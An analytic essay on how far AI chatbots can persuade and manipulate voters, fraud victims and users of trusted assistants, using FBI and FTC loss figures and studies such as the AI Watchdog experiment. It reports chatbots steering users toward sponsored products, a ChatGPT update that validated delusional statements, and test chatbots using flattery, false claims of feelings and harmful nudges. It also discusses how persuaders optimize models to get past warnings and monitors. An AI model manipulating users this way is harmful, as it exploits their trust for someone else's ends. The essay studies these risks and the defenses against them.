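Voters already use chatbots this way. WTOP (2026) reports that people now ask campaigns whether claims ChatGPT has made about their community or a candidate are true. When a NOTUS reporter asked about the crime record of Roy Cooper, a Senate candidate in North Carolina, ChatGPT described how critics portray him as soft on crime. A voter could get the same answer without seeing an advertisement or replying to a text.

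Campaigns are trying to influence these answers. WTOP describes software that lets them monitor what ChatGPT and Google's AI say about them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* summarizes a study that found chatbots draw on party platforms, campaign websites and YouTube interviews. The study advised campaigns to publish clearer material on specific issues and to start from a problem, as a voter asking a chatbot would. This can be honest, since voters may well want to know a candidate's position, but they may not realize that a campaign wrote the material behind the answer.

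Chatbot companies can reach people even more easily, because users already talk to their chatbots. In Chen and colleagues' tests, running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all of the $48 to $74 spent per persuaded voter went toward getting people to talk to it. If a company told its own chatbot to favor a policy, and each conversation still had a 5% chance of persuading someone, the cost would fall to about $1 per persuaded person. The effect might be smaller, though, in a conversation that began with a question about something else.

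People can still ask where an answer came from or check it elsewhere. The voters who ask a campaign whether ChatGPT was right are checking its answer, although the campaign has its own reasons to prefer one answer.

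## What this implies for the risk of manipulation

The harm from AI manipulation depends on how many people it reaches as well as how well they resist it. A simple product combines the two:

people changed = people contacted × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1% of them talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot changes the minds of 10% of those people, and 40% of the changes last until the election, the campaign gains 400 supporters. The 1% is close to the reply rates that campaign chatbots got in 2026, and the 40% is close to the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month.

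### More conversations can offset a warning

Suppose a warning halves the effect of each conversation, as Orchinik and Rand's did by the more favorable of their two estimates. The campaign gains 200 supporters instead of 400, but it can make up the loss by having twice as many conversations. In general, if a defense removes a share r of the effect, the persuader needs 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as many conversations. That is a third more if the defense removes a quarter of the effect, and ten times as many if it removes 90%.

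A campaign can make up for a less persuasive chatbot only if it can get more voters to engage. If skepticism halved the chatbot's effect, a campaign that had texted a million voters would have to text another million or double its reply rate, and voters already ignore most texts. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, the cost per persuaded voter would also rise from $48–74 to $96–148, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

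The table applies the product to four kinds of threat. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the results differ in kind, so the last column isn't a ranking of the harms.

| Threat | People contacted | Share who engage | Changed by the conversation | Share of changes that last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 400 supporters |
| Fraud | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100%, if the money is gone | 10 victims |
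| Assistant people already use | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10% | 40% | 40,000 people |
| Officials or staff | 10 | 100% | 10% | 100%, if the decision is final | 1 decision |

### Mass political messaging

Voters' best defense against mass messaging is to ignore it, and so far this seems to have kept the risk low. The campaign in the table is about the size of the one in Wisconsin, and 400 supporters would change the result only in an extremely close election.

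Voters who do engage have less protection. Simon describes an experiment during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video ads do.

But each person in such an experiment hears from only one chatbot. In a real campaign, the other side can use its own chatbot, and voters also hear from friends, journalists and opposing ads. If two equally persuasive campaigns reach the same voters, much of their effect should cancel out. The risk is greater if only one side has a persuasive chatbot, or if a campaign goes unanswered because nobody knows about it.

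### Fraud

A scammer could make a lot of money by persuading ten people in a million, even though a political campaign with the same success rate would have wasted its money. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the average investment scam reported that year cost the victim about $118,500, so ten victims would bring in nearly $1.2 million. Training that made the average person more careful would do little to prevent these losses if it didn't help the few people most at risk.

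The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, it also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
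| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $0.93 billion | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true AI share could be much higher, because victims can't report AI they didn't notice. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment scams don't realize how much AI was involved. But some people may wrongly blame AI, and a scam that used AI might have worked without it. Because this was the first count, it can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

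The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion the year before. It attributes the long-term rise largely to more people losing $100,000 or more, and gives no figure for losses involving AI. These losses can't be added to those reported by the FBI, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint center.

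The FTC and the FBI don't capture all fraud losses in their reported totals. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024 once unreported losses are included. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate of all losses is also about seven times the FBI's total, so its AI figure probably isn't independent evidence about AI.

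AI also can't explain most of the growth in reported scam losses since 2020. The FTC's yearly figures imply that these losses roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

AI could still make fraud worse by replacing labor. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, as largely the work of criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. It also reports that AI lets scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. If Herley is right that scammers use absurd emails to avoid wasting time on doubters, conversations that take less labor would let them pursue the doubters too. In fraud, therefore, engagement can grow, and persuaders could offset a warning by contacting more people.

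### Assistants and companions that people trust

Close to 100% of people already engage with an assistant they use every day. In the table, such an assistant persuades 100 times as many people as the text campaign does. A warning that halved its effect would still leave 20,000 people persuaded. The company couldn't easily make up for the warning by doubling its users, but it could have the assistant raise the subject more often. Researchers don't yet know how much a second or tenth conversation adds to the effect.

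The 10% effect is a guess here, but people do act on what chatbots tell them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% followed it. Following advice is often sensible, so these figures show how much influence a chatbot can have rather than how often it misuses that influence.

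Noticing an AI's influence may not help people much in resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them toward sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. In another experiment, people who correctly noticed the steering still often chose the promoted product. The investors in Rahman and colleagues' study reacted similarly.

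Learning from experience is also a weak defense against manipulation, because people need feedback to learn and a good assistant makes few errors they could learn from. AI companions may be harder to resist, since a user who is fond of one has a reason not to look for ulterior motives, but there is less evidence about them.

Users are protected mainly because most companies have little to gain from turning a popular assistant against them, and a lot to lose if someone finds out. This protection is weaker for advertising, where the company does gain. It also doesn't prevent accidents. OpenAI once had to roll back an update after ChatGPT began excessively validating harmful or delusional statements. But a central provider can also correct such behavior for all its users at once, as OpenAI did.

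### Officials and staff

A persuader who wants a contract, a payment or a favorable ruling may need to sway only one person. It can then spend weeks on that person, so the cost of a conversation hardly matters.

The closest evidence is on business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as an executive or supplier to get an employee to send money. The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000 per complaint. It was about $224,000 in the 135 complaints that mentioned AI, though a few large cases could account for the difference. The FBI has also warned of malicious messages from people posing as senior US officials.

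An assistant that staff consult every day could influence them without impersonating anyone, by favoring one option in its summaries and recommendations. There is little direct evidence about this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three methods of making people think before accepting the AI's view all failed to reduce its biasing influence.

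Organizations can require a second person to approve a decision, a defense that individuals usually lack. This works against a scammer who has fooled one employee, but less well if both people consulted the same AI assistant, which may have misled them in the same way.

### How persuaders respond to defenses

Persuaders can respond to readers' defenses by changing whatever gives them away. If readers learn that AI overuses certain words, a persuader can instruct the model to avoid them. Russell and colleagues' results with expert readers suggest that this mainly fools people who rely on one simple rule.

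A persuader can also build trust before asking for anything. The FBI says that in cryptocurrency investment scams, the scammer often makes contact through a text or a dating app and moves the conversation to a private channel. The victim then invests on a fake platform that shows fake profits, which encourages larger investments. By the time the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer seems to have an excellent record, so the victim has learned from experience to trust them.

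Finally, persuaders can test many versions of a message and keep the best. They can also optimize the model itself. Simon notes that in the largest published experiments, training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than using a bigger model did.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, a speculative essay written when GPT-3 was new, argues that AI persuaders may gain an advantage from faster feedback. People have become better at recognizing older propaganda, whose makers learned slowly from noisy feedback. A system that talks to millions of people can learn from all of them continuously.

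Campaigns could improve their chatbots' persuasion much faster than people learn to resist it. Suppose a campaign wants to know whether a new instruction raises the share of people its chatbot persuades from 10% to 13%. By a rough calculation, it would need about 1,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A campaign chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, so the test could take a day or two. By comparison, eight months of phishing training barely improved hospital employees' performance.

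However, persuaders need feedback too. At a 1% reply rate, the campaign would have to text about 360,000 people to get its 3,600 conversations. It would also learn only what voters said in the chat, since it can't see how they voted. If it optimized the chatbot for agreement at the end of a conversation, the chatbot's effect might soon fade. A scammer, by contrast, knows a message has worked when the money arrives. Persuaders will therefore probably adapt fastest in fraud and sales, and more slowly in politics.

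### Software that warns people during a chat

Spam blacklists showed that software can adapt about as fast as persuaders do. An argument is harder to filter than a phishing link, but a language model can at least read the conversation and point out suspicious persuasion tactics.

AI Watchdog, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested in an experiment with 150 Americans, works this way. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. At ten fixed points, the researchers had it use a manipulative tactic. There were five kinds:

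- flattering the user
- favoring one brand
- claiming human feelings or memories
- slipping in topics the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful

After each tactic, participants chose whether to go along with the chatbot's suggestion.

A separate language model checked every reply. When it suspected a tactic, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the tactic and asked the participant to reconsider. Some participants could dismiss this warning, while others had to write a response before continuing. Two other groups got a briefing beforehand instead. Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative.

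| Help participants received | Went along with the chatbot | Manipulative messages they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from the briefings, and it can't show that requiring a response made the warning worse.

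The clearest benefit was in the choice of hotel, where the chatbot promoted one that had lower ratings and cost more than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning. For most of the other suggestions, it is less obvious that refusing was the better choice, because a suggestion can be sensible even when it comes with a compliment.

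People who got this warning resisted more but didn't flag more messages. They may have seen no point in flagging a message that the warning had already marked. But they also didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards, so perhaps a brief interruption helps people reconsider even if they never conclude that someone is manipulating them.

The main problem is false alarms. In the group with the dismissible warning, the software missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 planned tactics and flagged an average of 4.1 of the other 18 replies, so people saw about 13 warnings in 28 replies. Some of the alarms on those other 18 replies may have been correct, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and found tactics in only 2% of replies that weren't supposed to contain any. They don't report whether people in this group also rejected more of the chatbot's honest suggestions, so part of the benefit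 may have come from general suspicion.

Real chatbots presumably manipulate people less often than this one did. If 1 reply in 100 were manipulative and the software made errors at the same rates, only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. Users would probably start to ignore them. A better detector could fix this, and the experiment used an older language model, Llama 3.3.

A monitor also has to be trustworthy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that someone could use the same kind of interruption to steer people, and that a monitor could identify which users are easiest to influence. They recommend independent audits and running the monitor on the user's device, although their prototype ran on a server.

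### Stopping the harm after persuasion succeeds

Banks can sometimes protect victims who have already fallen for a scam. In 2024, an FBI team asked banks to freeze suspicious transfers in 2,651 incidents. According to the FTC, the banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million involved, or 72%. Freezing transfers is far more effective than any training program in the phishing research, but these incidents made up only about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI that year. Victims have to report quickly, and more than half of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which is usually hard to recover.

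Coordination among government agencies could also help. *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from the US government's audit agency, GAO, reports that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, mostly independently of one another.

No bank can reverse a change of opinion, so this approach does nothing about political persuasion.

### Requirements and tests for models

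Developers can also limit what their models will do. In Costello and colleagues' research, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and this didn't depend on users noticing the manipulation. Such instructions help most with assistants, where one company controls the model. A scammer who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, can leave the instruction out. A model that uses only true facts can still mislead people by leaving others out.

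Some developers test their models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. The company set a "critical capability level", a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior and cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold as exploratory and reports using experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues to test Gemini 3 Pro. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers persuasion and manipulation as one of seven risk areas.

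These tests can catch a dangerous model before millions of people use it, but they may miss some of the harm. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so they measured small changes in belief and behavior as a stand-in. Their results also differed by country and topic, so a model that seems safe in a British experiment on public policy might not be safe for Indians asking about their health. And a single conversation can't show how much an assistant might influence someone over a year.

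The framework also classifies harmful manipulation as misuse. That category fits a scammer or a propagandist better than it fits a company that steers its own users, the case where people's defenses are weakest.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative AI, could apply to that case. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as prohibiting AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that talked lonely users out of their savings would probably fall under the ban.

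The harm requirement leaves out a lot. If an assistant moved ten million people two points toward its maker's view of a tax, it would be hard to show significant harm to any one of them, even if the total effect on an election was large. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that small individual harms add up across a society. Evidence from private conversations may also be hard to get.

The ban is unlikely to stop scammers, who are already breaking the law. The FTC acknowledges that the threat of civil penalties won't always deter people willing to commit crimes, and that cases against foreign companies are difficult and expensive. Laws have the most influence over companies with a reputation and assets to protect, including most providers of popular AI assistants.

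### Will persuasion outrun people's defenses?

Some people expect AI to become so persuasive that human defenses will hardly matter. In a comment that opens *Persuasion Tools*, Wei Dai imagines systems that produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience, so that people could no longer join a discussion without risking their values.

The essay gives several reasons to take the risk of manipulation seriously. Some strategies work only after a lot of refinement, and an AI could learn from millions of conversations, which no human persuader has had. Persuasion also doesn't require an AI that can do everything else humans can, so it might improve before other dangerous abilities do. The essay still predicts gradual progress, with defenses improving too, and a modest decline in how well society reasons, though it doesn't rule out something more extreme.

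Laboratory tests may also understate what models can do. Linch notes that when OpenAI had people rate arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, GPT-4o did about as well as the 78th percentile of human writers. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum, AI accounts reached about the 98th. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI measured ratings while the Zurich experiment measured whether people changed their minds, and the Zurich researchers posted only the best of several drafts.

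Others, including Simon, expect attention and existing beliefs to keep limiting persuasion however good the arguments become. The evidence from 2026 supports this for uninvited messages, and even in experiments that paid people to take part, the best AI left many unconvinced. There is also an evolutionary argument that people who gave in easily to strangers would have done badly, so simple tricks that work on everyone probably don't exist.

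The skeptics' case is weaker for AI assistants. People give them attention freely, and after months of good answers an assistant is a familiar source. Competing messages may offer little protection if people ask the same assistant to evaluate them. Existing beliefs would still limit an assistant's influence, but people bring it many questions on which they don't yet have a firm view, such as which hotel to book or which treatment to try.

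The two sides may both be right about different threats. They disagree most about what an assistant with a consistent aim could do to the same people over months or years. The closest test so far, the four-week Italian study, can't settle this because its chatbots weren't trying to persuade people of a position.
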